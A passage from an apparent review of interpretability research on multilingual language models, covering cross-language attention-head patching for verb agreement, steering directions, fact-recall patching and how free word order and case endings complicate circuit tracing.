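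Even if the neurons were readable, there could also be superposition elsewhere in the model. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can have several meanings for reasons other than superposition, so polysemanticity and superposition need separate evidence. In GPT-2 XL, the residual stream has 1,600 numbers at each position, while the feedforward blocks have 307,200 neurons. The residual stream might still have to pack many concepts into few dimensions even if every neuron had a single meaning.

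If Cammarata is right, researchers could draw attribution graphs with the model's own neurons as nodes. They wouldn't need to train a transcoder or include error terms, and they wouldn't risk using a replacement whose mechanism differs from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues had suggested that graphs of neurons could be useful. But when they tested the 18-layer model, they found that transcoder features did substantially better than neurons on measures of interpretability and accuracy, even after they set weak neuron activations to zero to make the neurons easier to interpret. Repeating that comparison on Qwen3-32B would show more about whether a replacement is needed than another count of neurons' meanings.

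An online post, *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, traces neurons directly in the smaller Gemma model. It reports that small sets of neurons have large effects on the output, although activity is spread over many more. The method estimates effects from gradients and overpredicts the effect of large changes. Many of the neurons also had no clear meaning and could be described only by their role, such as selecting an answer. Cammarata, quoted in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, suggests asking what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out, which may make the lack of a clear meaning less of a problem. Answering that question requires intervening on the neuron as well as listing the texts that activate it.

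A graph of neurons would still need an account of attention, because with fixed attention weights it would fail to explain "Aunt Sally" for the same reason as a graph of features. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, also expects attention to need its own method, although he considers the feedforward blocks fairly tractable already.

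## Subject-verb agreement traced in 29 languages

Attribution graphs don't explain why attention heads attend to the tokens they do, and most of the experiments described so far used only English. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) tested attention heads directly in 29 languages to find out whether a model relies on the same heads to choose a verb's ending in languages such as Spanish, Finnish and Hindi. If so, a trace or an intervention developed in one language might also work in the others.

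They used six models from five families: BLOOM 7B1, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. The verb changes with the subject in 24 of the languages and stays the same in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish. English is in between, because only the third person singular has its own ending ("he speaks").

Every prompt was a translation of "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]", and the model had to continue with the right verb form. The clean and corrupted prompts differed only in the pronoun, with four pairs: "I" and singular "you", "I" and "he", "we" and "they", and "he" and "they". Gidi and colleagues copied the output of each head, one at a time, from the clean run into the corrupted run, which gave a map with one number per head. They used 50 prompts for each pronoun pair and patched in both directions.

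Two filters determined which prompts were usable. The first kept a verb only if its two forms differed only in the last token. Spanish "meto" and "metes" passed because the model splits them into "met" + "o" and "met" + "es". "Conozco" and "conoces" failed because their tokens already differ after "con". The second filter removed prompts that the model did not complete correctly. Five of the original 34 languages had too few prompts left in every model.

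### Two measures of recovery

Target-logit recovery is the average rise in the logit of the correct token when head *h* in layer $\ell$ is patched:

$$M_{\text{target}}(\ell,h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(L^{(i)}_{\text{patch}}[y_{\text{clean}}] - L^{(i)}_{\text{corr}}[y_{\text{clean}}]\Big)$$

Here $y_{\text{clean}}$ is the last token of the verb form that fits the clean prompt. Minimal-pair recovery instead uses $\Delta$, the average logit difference between this token and the one that fits the corrupted prompt:

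$$M_{\text{pair}}(\ell,h) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patch}} - \Delta_{\text{corr}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corr}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the patch restores the whole difference between the two runs. (The original formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator.)

The two measures can disagree completely, as in this invented example with "Tú metes" as the clean form and "Yo meto" as the corrupted one:

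| Run | Logit of "es" | Logit of "o" | Logit difference | Target-logit recovery | Minimal-pair recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9 | 5 | 4 | – | – |
| Corrupted | 6 | 8 | −2 | – | – |
| Corrupted, head A patched | 8 | 10 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Corrupted, head B patched | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Head A makes both endings more likely but doesn't help the model choose between them. Head B lowers the logit of the wrong ending, which moves the model's preference halfway back to its clean value. Target-logit recovery doesn't detect this because the logit of "es" stays the same.

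Minimal-pair recovery needs two different verb forms, so it doesn't work for Swedish, which uses "talar" with every pronoun. Gidi and colleagues used target-logit recovery for every comparison involving languages without agreement endings. In Swedish, target-logit recovery measures how far a head restores the logit of "talar" to its value after the clean pronoun.

### How similar the maps are

To compare two languages, Gidi and colleagues took the absolute value of every number in both maps and calculated the correlation, always within the same model. With minimal-pair recovery, the average correlation between languages with verb endings was 0.59. It varied by pronoun pair:

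| Pronoun pair | Restoring the first pronoun's form | Restoring the second pronoun's form |
|---|---|---|
| I / you | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| I / he | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| we / they | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| he / they | 0.56 | 0.54 |

A correlation of 0.59 means that one map accounts for about 35% of the variation in the other. The correlations varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.32, but were mostly positive even between unrelated languages. With target-logit recovery, similarity was lower and more variable. Gidi and colleagues conclude that models share heads across languages most for choosing between endings, and less for the other factors that make a verb form likely.

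The result seems to depend mainly on the strongest heads. Cosine similarity gave much the same pattern as ordinary correlation, but rank correlation, which gives more weight to the many weak heads, produced noisier results. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy in a language explained the similarities, and instruction tuning did not change them consistently. In a smaller BLOOM model, the maps of different languages generally became more alike during training.

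Target-logit recovery also separated languages with verb endings from those without. In every model family, maps were more similar between two languages with endings than between one with endings and one without. English maps were closer to those of languages with endings when the pronoun pair included "he", which requires a choice between forms such as "speak" and "speaks". This shift appeared in all six models and was largest in Gemma and BLOOM and smaller in Mistral and Llama 2.

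Gidi and colleagues infer that models share heads when languages require the same grammatical operation. Noise could also explain the results. If the correct verb is "talar" after every pronoun, changing the pronoun may hardly affect its logit. The map would then consist largely of small, erratic effects and correlate weakly with any other map. This would also explain why languages without endings had fairly dissimilar maps even among themselves, and why English maps became more similar once the pronoun made a difference. Making two maps of the same language from separate sets of prompts would help to distinguish these explanations. If two Swedish maps barely matched each other, their poor match with Spanish would be little evidence that models use different heads for the two languages.

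### Where the shared heads attend

Two languages could rely on the same head for different reasons, so Gidi and colleagues also examined attention. For each map, they took the 20 heads with the largest effects and measured what share of attention went to each part of the prompt just before the model predicted the final token:

| Measure used to choose the heads | Languages | Pronoun | Infinitive | Other tokens |
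|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal-pair recovery | With endings | 28.8% | 2.3% | 68.9% |
| Target-logit recovery | With endings | 29.1% | 2.4% | 68.5% |
| Target-logit recovery | Without endings | 17.7% | 6.1% | 76.2% |

When a head was in the top 20 for two languages, they compared its three shares between those languages. The average similarity was about 0.93 under both measures, which they take as evidence that shared heads have similar functions.

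This is weaker evidence than it looks. Each profile is three shares that add up to one, and "other tokens" usually takes the largest, so profiles will tend to be similar. Gidi and colleagues don't say which similarity measure they used, but the average profiles in the last two rows of the table, which they describe as a stark contrast, have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and a correlation of 0.97. Individual heads vary more than averages do, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a score of 0.93 doesn't rule out different functions. Much of the attention to other tokens may also go to the first token, as it often does in language models.

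Another problem is that the pronoun comes right before the verb, so a head that always attends to the previous token would appear to identify the subject whenever the verb has a stem such as "met". When the whole verb is one token, the model predicts it from the pronoun's position, so a head that simply attends to its own position would appear to do so too.

### Same heads, possibly different work

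The maps use absolute values, so they leave out whether each head helps or hurts, which matters for comparing mechanisms. Suppose four heads have effects of 0.5, −0.2, 0 and 0 in one language and −0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0 in another. Each of the first two heads helps in one language and hurts in the other, yet the maps have a correlation of 1 instead of the −1 they would have with signs. Gidi and colleagues chose absolute values because they were comparing where the important heads are, but we can't tell from the correlation whether those heads have the same effect.

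Some heads are also useful for almost any task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) gives previous-token heads and induction heads as examples. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) found some overlap between the components of every pair of tasks they studied in GPT-2 small. They then ran one task's circuit on another task. Across all pairs, overlap correlated with success at 0.86, but moderate overlap did not reliably predict it. The circuit for completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems" and the circuit for completing "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania" shared 58% of their combined components. The first circuit did 61% as well on the capitals task as that task's own circuit, but the capitals circuit did only 20% as well on the first task as the first circuit.

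Researchers could run the same test on the 29 languages by ablating every head except those that matter most in Spanish and checking whether the model still conjugates Finnish verbs. They could also compare the connections between heads. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that different tasks in a Gemma model shared far more components than connections. Even on a single task, a model can produce the same answers through largely separate connections. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues searched for pairs of circuits with as little in common as possible. They found two for the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 that both got every answer right but shared only 96 of 2,351 connections. Such a search doesn't show how much circuits for the same task usually differ.

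Overlap also depends on how finely researchers divide the model, and can look extensive at one level of detail but slight at another. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) studied single numbers in the residual stream, which they call units. For each kind of agreement, they selected the 1% of units that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In a Gemma 3 model, the sets for English and Russian agreement overlapped by about 10% on average, and those for English and Chinese by about 2%, compared with 1% expected by chance. For subject-verb agreement alone, overlap ranged from zero between Tamil and Breton to 72% between Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Across 57 languages, overlap rose with grammatical similarity, with a rank correlation of 0.46. These figures don't contradict the head maps,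 because the units respond to errors and may not determine which verb the model produces.

The filters probably also make languages look more alike. They tend to remove verbs whose stems change, which leaves many cases where the model only has to add the right ending to a stem already in its input. Keeping only correct answers is reasonable for studying how models succeed, but it excludes cases where the model used a different method and got the answer wrong.

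The fixed template has a similar effect. Subject and verb are always next to each other in the same order, with no competing noun, so the model doesn't have to find the right noun first, as it does in "The keys to the cabinet". The template also resembles a grammar table, so the model might treat the task as filling in a table. It could use that same skill across languages but a different one in ordinary sentences. Gidi and colleagues acknowledge that their maps may not fully generalise to natural text, and that they did not examine the feedforward blocks.

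### An English direction that changes Spanish verbs

An earlier and much smaller study, *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024), has stronger evidence of a shared mechanism. It used full English and Spanish sentences with a clause between the subject and the verb. In Gemma 2B, patching identified the same attention head in both languages, head 7 in layer 13.

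They then examined what this head wrote at the last position. Along the direction in which its outputs varied most across the English sentences, singular and plural subjects were clearly separate. To test whether the model used this direction in Spanish, they added it to the head's output or subtracted it:

$$h' = h \pm \alpha\, d_{\text{English}}$$

where *h* is the head's output, $d_{\text{English}}$ has length 1 and $\alpha$ sets the strength. On average, adding it made the model prefer a plural Spanish verb after a singular subject, and subtracting it did the reverse after a plural subject. In one example, the singular forms "era", "es" and "fue" disappeared from the ten most likely tokens and the plural forms "son" and "eran" appeared, while most of the other tokens stayed.

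The same vector had the same effect in both languages, which is better evidence of a shared function than a matching location, since two different functions could share a location by coincidence. The evidence is still limited because both languages mark number on the verb and belong to the same broad language family. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also chose $\alpha$ on separate examples to get a suitable effect, and they report averages, so the verb may not have changed in every sentence. They found a similar head in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, but in Gemma 2 2B the English direction reversed the preference for plural subjects and only weakened it for singular ones.

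Even in Gemma 2B, later layers use the signal differently in English and Spanish. In both languages, a neuron in layer 13 responds to it and promotes plural or singular verbs. But the model relies more on the feedforward block in layer 17 for Spanish than for English, and one neuron in that block promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English. The mechanism is therefore only partly shared, which a map of attention heads alone would not show.

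The study also suggests caution about inferring a head's function from its attention. Head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect on the verb, but it spread its attention broadly over the sentence. The head that focused on the subject, in layer 17, had less effect. Head 7 could have read the subject's grammatical number from later positions that already contained it.

### Testing a direction across more languages

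In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test to 15 languages and four models, although not every part covered all 15 languages. For number agreement, they used sentences such as "The man near the cabinet is". They used distributed alignment search to learn a direction in one language, then used that direction to change the verb in another. They did the same for the choice between "he" and "she" and for a construction with "what".

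In all four models, directions from one language had more effect in other languages than in two controls. One control replaced the verbs with unrelated words, because a direction that still worked there would not be specific to agreement. The other applied each direction to a different construction. Following Kumon and Yanaka, Boguraev and colleagues also tested number agreement and the "what" construction with new answer words, and transfer between languages remained broadly above the controls.

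Transfer was stronger between languages with more similar grammar. Such languages also tend to share more tokens and related words, and the effects of these three factors could not be separated in the data. But shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, because directions also transferred between languages with different scripts.

These results support a shared representation of number, but they don't establish that the same heads carry it or that the rest of the mechanism is shared. Boguraev and colleagues cite Arabic, which has a separate form for exactly two. A direction found in English might work less well in Arabic, but that alone wouldn't show how the model handles the extra form. Their number sentences also put the subject before the verb, as did the other two studies' prompts, so none of these experiments tested whether the mechanism still works when the verb comes first.

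## Languages with flexible word order

In English, "The boy sees the girl" and "The girl sees the boy" contain the same words, and only their order shows who sees whom. In Russian, the endings of the nouns show it, so speakers can reorder the sentence for emphasis. All six orders of subject, verb and object are acceptable, as Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova (2021) note in *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street*. Four sentences with the verb in the middle illustrate the problem for tracing:

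| Meaning | Boy first | Girl first |
|---|---|---|
| The boy sees the girl | Мальчик видит девочку (*malchik vidit devochku*) | Девочку видит мальчик (*devochku vidit malchik*) |
| The girl sees the boy | Мальчика видит девочка (*malchika vidit devochka*) | Девочка видит мальчика (*devochka vidit malchika*) |

The two sentences in each row differ in word order but not in roles. The two in each column have the nouns in the same order, but different endings reverse the roles. A trace of the relation "subject of" should therefore link the verb to *malchik* in both sentences in the top row and to *devochka* in both in the bottom row. A trace that always links the verb to the first noun is wrong for two of the four sentences.

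A noun's ending alone does not always show its role. The *-a* in *malchika* marks an object, while the *-a* in *devochka* marks a subject, because the two nouns follow different patterns. Some nouns also look the same in both roles. In "Мать любит дочь" (*mat lyubit doch*, "the mother loves the daughter"), neither noun's form shows its role, and readers normally take the first as the subject. To handle Russian well, a model would have to use endings in most sentences and position in a few. If a model always treats the first noun as the subject, a faithful trace should show that mistake.

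### When the tokenizer splits off the ending

A tokenizer may separate a noun's ending from its stem, or split the word somewhere else entirely. Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, give the example of the Czech verb "maluje" ("paints"), which a tokenizer might split into "ma" and "luje". For the Russian sentences, suppose an invented tokenizer that splits neatly:

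| Sentence | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy sees the girl | malchik | vidit | devochk | u | – |
| The girl sees the boy | malchik | a | vidit | devochk | a |

Under the causal mask, the vector at *malchik* is identical in these two sentences, since the model has processed nothing else yet. Copying it from one run into the other therefore can't change anything, at any layer. The boy's role becomes readable one token later. In the second sentence that token is the ending *a*, and in the first it is *vidit*, because the start of a new word shows that *malchik* had no ending. A researcher who patched only *malchik* might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the boy's role at the noun.

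The extra token also shifts every token after it. Token 2 is a verb in one sentence and a case ending in the other, so copying the state at token 2 between the runs would put a verb's state in the position of a case ending.

### Patching by position copies the wrong role

Patching by position can fail even if every word is a single token. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents subjects in the same way in both orders. The researcher copies the state at the first word of *malchik vidit devochku* into the first word of *devochku vidit malchik*. This replaces the object, the girl, with a second copy of the subject, the boy, so the patched run has no object. If the model can no longer answer whom the boy sees, that doesn't show that it treats the two orders differently.

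Copying the first word's state to the third word instead replaces a subject with the same subject, so the answer should stay the same if the state carries only the noun and its role.

Averaging effects by token position over many prompts can also hide which noun matters more. Suppose that restoring the subject's state always raises the logit difference by 4 and restoring the object's state always raises it by 1 (invented numbers). If the subject comes first in half the prompts and last in the other half, a map by position shows (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 at both noun positions, as if the two nouns mattered equally. A map by grammatical role shows the correct values of 4 for the subject and 1 for the object. The 29-language study of agreement avoided this problem because its template always put the pronoun before the verb.

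### A verb can't read a subject that follows it

In *malchik vidit devochku*, the vector at *vidit* can contain information about the boy. In *devochku vidit malchik*, the causal mask rules this out, because the boy comes later. The table gives the earliest word at which the model can form each relation:

| Sentence | "Subject of" | "Object of" |
|---|---|---|
| malchik vidit devochku | vidit | devochku |
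| devochku vidit malchik | malchik | vidit |

A search for attention heads that link verbs to their subjects by checking only what the verb attends to will miss the relation in the second sentence, where the subject comes after the verb. To link the two, a head at *malchik* would have to attend back to the verb, or a head at a later token would have to attend to both words. Grammatical annotation marks the same link in both sentences, but a text-generating model has to form it at different token positions and may use different heads.

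Word order also affects tests of agreement. After *devochku*, the model predicts the verb before the subject appears. Both the singular *vidit* and the plural *vidyat* can be correct, so a patch has no single right answer to restore. A researcher could instead test whether *vidyat* raises the probability of a plural subject such as *malchiki* ("boys").

Encoders such as BERT have no causal mask, so a verb token can attend to a subject on either side of it. Most of the experiments described below used encoders, so their results may not apply to models that generate text from left to right.

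### Recalling facts when the answer must come last

The causal mask also limited Fierro and colleagues, who traced how three multilingual models recall facts in English and ten other languages. EuroLLM and XGLM generate text from left to right, so the researchers could use only sentence templates that ended with the answer. Many languages have few such templates. In Japanese, where the verb comes last, "Chopin was born in Poland" becomes roughly "Chopin, in Poland, was born". A prompt that stops before "Poland" leaves out the verb, so it doesn't specify which fact about Chopin to recall. The third model, mT5, can fill a gap anywhere in a sentence, so the researchers could use every template with it.

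They kept only facts that a model completed correctly. The table shows how many were left for EuroLLM and mT5 in seven of the languages:

| Language | Tried with EuroLLM | Correct | Tried with mT5 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,147 | 2,332 (56%) | 3,853 | 1,543 (40%) |
| Russian | 4,133 | 1,680 (41%) | 3,826 | 683 (18%) |
| Turkish | 2,278 | 799 (35%) | 4,033 | 1,058 (26%) |
| Korean | 1,444 | 308 (21%) | 3,783 | 630 (17%) |
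| Japanese | 1,790 | 42 (2%) | 4,124 | 358 (9%) |
| Hebrew | 4,403 | 107 (2%) | 4,064 | 565 (14%) |
| Persian | 4,388 | 31 (1%) | 3,814 | 406 (11%) |

Fierro and colleagues left Japanese, Hebrew and Persian out of their main analysis of EuroLLM because so few facts remained. Word order is only part of the reason. It left them with less than half as many facts to try in Japanese as in English, even though they relaxed another filter for Japanese, but EuroLLM then got 98% of those Japanese facts wrong. EuroLLM did far better on Turkish and Korean, which also put the verb last.

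Weak training coverage is the more likely cause for Hebrew and Persian, since neither is among EuroLLM's 35 training languages. Japanese is among them, so its result is harder to explain. The model may have seen little Japanese text, or the few templates that end with the answer may sound unnatural. Requiring the model's answer to match the expected one exactly may also have lowered the success rate. Japanese had the lowest success rate of the eleven languages in mT5 too, so the need to put the answer last can't be the whole explanation. Running EuroLLM on the same facts in natural and unnatural Japanese wordings would help separate these causes.

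For the languages with enough facts, Fierro and colleagues copied the state at the last position of an English prompt into a prompt in another language. The model gives its answer after the last position in every prompt, so this patch doesn't depend on the order of the earlier words.

They first patched between prompts about the same relation but different countries, such as "France's capital is" and "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is"). EuroLLM often gave the German capital in English, taking the country from the Spanish prompt and the language from the English one. This happened for 34% of Spanish, 25% of Turkish, 64% of Russian and 76% of Korean pairs. It gave the French capital in the other language for at most 5% of pairs in each of the four languages.

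They then patched between prompts about the same country but different relations, such as "France's capital is" and "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is"). In the middle layers, EuroLLM often answered with the capital, but in the language of the second prompt. The rates were 42% for Spanish, 57% for Turkish, 62% for Russian and 71% for Korean. The relation therefore seems to reach the last position before the output language does. In mT5, both arrive at about the same layers, and the rate of such answers never exceeded 7%.

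So a state that represents something like "give the capital", formed from an English prompt, also works on a country named in Russian, Turkish or Korean. This is good evidence of a shared representation, because the patch changed the model's answer in a specific way. But the prompts followed fixed templates, like those for the linear relation maps, and always ended with the answer. They also tested facts about a single subject, so the model didn't have to work out who did what to whom.

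### Scrambled sentences

A model that relied on case endings might perform better when the words are out of order. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) tested this on two multilingual encoders, mBERT and XLM-R, in English, German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. In about 300 sentences per language, they hid one noun, verb, adjective or adverb and checked whether the model recovered it exactly. They then repeated the test on altered versions of each sentence. The table gives the percentage of hidden words recovered in English and Russian.

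| Version of the sentence | mBERT, English | mBERT, Russian | XLM-R, English | XLM-R, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.9 | 27.6 | 30.3 | 29.3 |
| All words shuffled | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Only content words shuffled | 12.3 | 11.9 | 16.6 | 14.7 |
| Words swapped with their grammatical dependents | 6.0 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| All words in dictionary form | 16.7 | 11.9 | 21.8 | 12.6 |
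| Dictionary form, all words shuffled | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Russian case marking did not visibly protect the models' accuracy against shuffling. Shuffling all the words removed 96% to 97% of their accuracy in Russian and 93% to 98% in English. Shuffling only the content words removed 57% of mBERT's accuracy in Russian and 44% in English. However, this moved 27% of the Russian words and only 16% of the English ones, so mBERT lost less accuracy per moved word in Russian. That may be a sign of some protection, but accuracy needn't fall in proportion to the number of words moved.

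Putting every word in its dictionary form made both models lose 57% of their accuracy in Russian, about twice the loss in English. This test also fails to isolate case, because it removes tense and number and changes the word the model has to predict. It altered 56% of the Russian words but only 19% of the English ones.

These results show that the models are sensitive to word order, but not how they use it. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling also makes sentences ill-formed. Russian speakers can move the subject, verb and object, but they can't scatter prepositions and adjectives at random. A model that identified subjects purely by their endings could still fail to recover a hidden noun once shuffling had separated it from its adjective, since the adjective may be the best clue to the noun. The experiment also did not involve the models' internal states, so it can't show which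 attention heads, if any, use endings.

A fairer test would reorder only the subject, verb and object, which keeps a Russian sentence grammatical. Taktasheva and colleagues came closer in 2021 by moving whole clauses and phrases in English, Swedish and Russian, but they filtered out sentences that stayed well-formed after a clause was moved. They rebuilt each sentence's grammatical links from the weights of each attention head, before and after the reordering. More heads were unaffected in Russian than in the other two languages. That might reflect Russian's flexible word order, but a head that matched the grammar poorly to begin with would also show little change.

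### Whether flexible languages need position

Attention alone ignores word order, so transformers usually add position encodings, which mark where each token is. If word endings mark each word's role, a model of a language with flexible word order might need these encodings less. To test this, Tatariya, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2025), in *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility*, trained 21 encoders from scratch. Each of seven languages had one encoder with absolute positions, one with relative positions and one with none.

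They scored how freely each language orders subject and object, from 0 for a fixed order to 1 for an even mix of the two orders. English scored 0.20, Turkish 0.31, Basque 0.72, Hungarian 0.83 and Tamil 0.94. Turkish has case marking, but its order is fairly rigid by this measure, so case marking doesn't guarantee flexibility.

The benefit of position encodings showed no clear relation to how flexible a language's word order was. In Basque, accuracy at identifying grammatical links was 40 percentage points lower without position encodings than with relative ones. One likely reason is that a language with free order among subject, verb and object can still have stricter order elsewhere. Tamil had the freest order of subject and object in the sample but the most consistent order between words and their dependents. Also, in a sentence with two clauses, word endings can identify both subjects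 without showing which verb each belongs to.

The results were less clear on another test, which measured whether the models preferred sentences with correct agreement to sentences without it. Basque and Tamil models did about equally well with and without position encodings, but relative position encodings helped a great deal in Hungarian, which also has flexible word order. Tatariya and colleagues caution that their training settings may have put the models without position encodings at a disadvantage. A text-generating model would also keep some information about order without these encodings, because the causal mask lets each position attend to a different set of words.

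Mayer Martins and colleagues trained text-generating models on European Parliament speeches in ten languages. They rearranged the words of every sentence before training, using one fixed rearrangement for each sentence length, and measured how well the model then predicted the next token. More irregular orders made prediction harder in every language. The five languages usually classed as having free word order, including Czech and Finnish, were on average no more robust to rearrangement than the five classed as having fixed word order (*p* = 0.55). The structure of each language's vocabulary predicted robustness much better than whether its word order was classed as free or fixed. Flexible word order may therefore not explain other differences between languages either, including those in ICE's win rates.

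Shuffling tokens did more damage than shuffling whole words, especially in the Baltic, Slavic and Uralic languages, whose words tend to be split into more tokens. This supports the worry about splitting stems from endings. Moving tokens destroys the case marking whose benefit the scrambling test is supposed to measure. However, rearranging all sentences of the same length in the same way is very different from natural flexibility, where speakers choose an order for a reason.

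### Roles that a probe can read

Some studies looked for subject and object directly in a model's internal vectors. *Deep Subjecthood* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues, 2021) trained small classifiers on mBERT's vectors for nouns in 24 languages. Each classifier learned to tell subjects from objects using 1,012 examples of each from one language. In the upper-middle layers, accuracy exceeded 90% for most languages.

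They then applied each classifier to the other languages without retraining. Average accuracy was 82.6% at layer 10, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that relied only on one language's endings would fail in a language with different endings or none. So mBERT must represent subjects and objects in partly similar ways, whether a language marks them by order or by case.

This doesn't fully separate role from position. Subjects tend to come before objects even in many flexible languages, so a classifier could use that tendency across languages. Subjects are also more likely than objects to be people or animals. The classifiers used this cue, and were more likely to label a noun as a subject if it referred to a living thing, even among nouns with the same role. Case had a separate effect. In Finnish and Basque, the classifiers were more likely to label a noun as a subject if it was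 in the case typical of subjects, whatever its role in that sentence.

*When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) is a later study of English. The researchers swapped subjects and objects to make sentences like "The onion chopped the chef", so the words themselves no longer indicated their roles. They trained classifiers on ordinary sentences and tested them on both the original and swapped versions. In BERT's early layers, the classifiers relied mostly on the word itself, so they tended to label "chef" a subject wherever it stood. In the upper layers, they usually identified the role correctly in both versions. Results for GPT-2 were similar.

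A word's rough position couldn't explain this. When the researchers moved words by at most two places, which roughly preserved their positions, classifiers were close to chance on nouns in unexpected roles. The models must use finer details of English word order, such as which side of the verb a noun is on.

GPT-2's result would be hard to reproduce in Russian without case endings. When GPT-2 processes "The onion" at the start of a sentence, it hasn't reached the verb yet, but it can still predict that "onion" is the subject because English usually puts the subject first. In a Russian sentence that starts with *devochku* ("girl" in the accusative), the same prediction would be wrong, and only the ending would show it.

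Neither study tested whether the models use the information the classifiers found, and Darade and Thorat's experiment showed that this can't be assumed. Researchers could test it by changing the vector from "subject" to "object" and checking whether the model then reverses who did what.

### Changing order and case separately

Bisazza, Üstün and Sportel (2021) ran the most useful experiment for separating the effects of word order from those of case marking. In *On the Difficulty of Translating Free-Order Case-Marking Languages*, they rewrote the English side of 1.9 million English–French sentence pairs in several versions. Some versions had a fixed order, such as verb first. Others put the subject, verb and object in random order, either without case or with artificial endings that marked each noun's role. The researchers trained a separate translation model on each version.

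The models translated ordinary sentences and 7,200 others that still make sense with the nouns swapped, such as "The president thanks the minister". The scores below measure how closely the translation's word order matches the correct French, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Version of English | Ordinary sentences | Swappable sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, no case (average of four orders) | 84.5 | 97.6 |
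| Random order, no case | 84.2 | 74.1 |
| Random order, endings that show only number | 84.2 | 84.4 |
| Random order, endings that show role and number | 84.4 | 98.1 |

All four versions did about equally well on ordinary sentences, because the words usually show who did what. The versions differed on the swappable sentences, where nothing shows who thanked whom without word order or case. Clear endings solved this problem completely. Endings that show only number, which imitate the overlap in Russian between subject and object forms, helped only partly.

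So a transformer can learn to find roles from endings alone, but it needs more data. With 100,000 training sentences, the version with random order and case did far worse than the version with fixed order on the swappable sentences. With 10,000, it did worse than the version with random order and no case. A Russian model with little training might therefore rely on position, while a well-trained one might rely on endings.

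These translation models process the whole source sentence without a causal mask, so information from a subject could reach a verb that came before it. The study also measured only the translations, so it can't show whether the model combined the endings with the verb in the same place for every order.

### Aligning runs by role

The four Russian sentences could be used to test the effects of word order and case separately within one model. None of the studies described here ran this test. Bisazza and colleagues varied order and case but didn't intervene on internal states. Fierro and colleagues did intervene on internal states, but without varying order or case.

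The model would first read one of the four sentences and then a continuation that depends on who sees whom, such as "Взгляд принадлежит" (*vzglyad prinadlezhit*, "The gaze belongs to"). The next noun must take a different ending, *malchiku* or *devochke*, so the model can't just copy the noun that has the subject's form. The model has already read both nouns before it predicts this one, whatever their order, which avoids the problem of a subject that comes after the verb.

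Suppose the logit difference between "boy" and "girl" is as follows (again invented):

| Role marked by the endings | Boy first | Girl first |
|---|---|---|
| Boy is the subject | +4 | +2 |
| Girl is the subject | −2 | −4 |

The average is +3 in the top row and −3 in the bottom row, so reversing the endings changes the result by 6. The column averages are +1 and −1, so reversing the order changes the result by 2. This model relies mostly on case but is also biased towards the first noun. A model that relied only on position would have a case effect of zero.

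The next step is to patch by role. The researcher should choose nouns such as *devochka*, which have a visible ending both as subject and as object, so that the noun's last token always contains its case. The target could be "Анну видит девочка" (*Annu vidit devochka*, "The girl sees Anna"). The researcher replaces the state at the last token of *devochka* with the state from Olga in a sentence about Olga and Irina. Olga is the subject of that sentence in one run and the object in another.

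If the state carries her role as well as her identity, the first patch should make "Olga" a much more likely answer than the second. If both work equally well, the model probably determines the subject elsewhere, perhaps at a later token. Repeating the test with the other word order in the source sentence would show whether the state also depends on Olga's position in the sentence. Some difference is likely, because the model can use the verb and the other noun when it processes a noun at the end of a sentence, but not when it processes one at the start.

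Pairs like *mat lyubit doch* would serve as a control. Their endings don't distinguish subject from object, so a head that relies on case should matter less there. If ablating it did as much damage as in the other sentences, the head probably doesn't rely on case.
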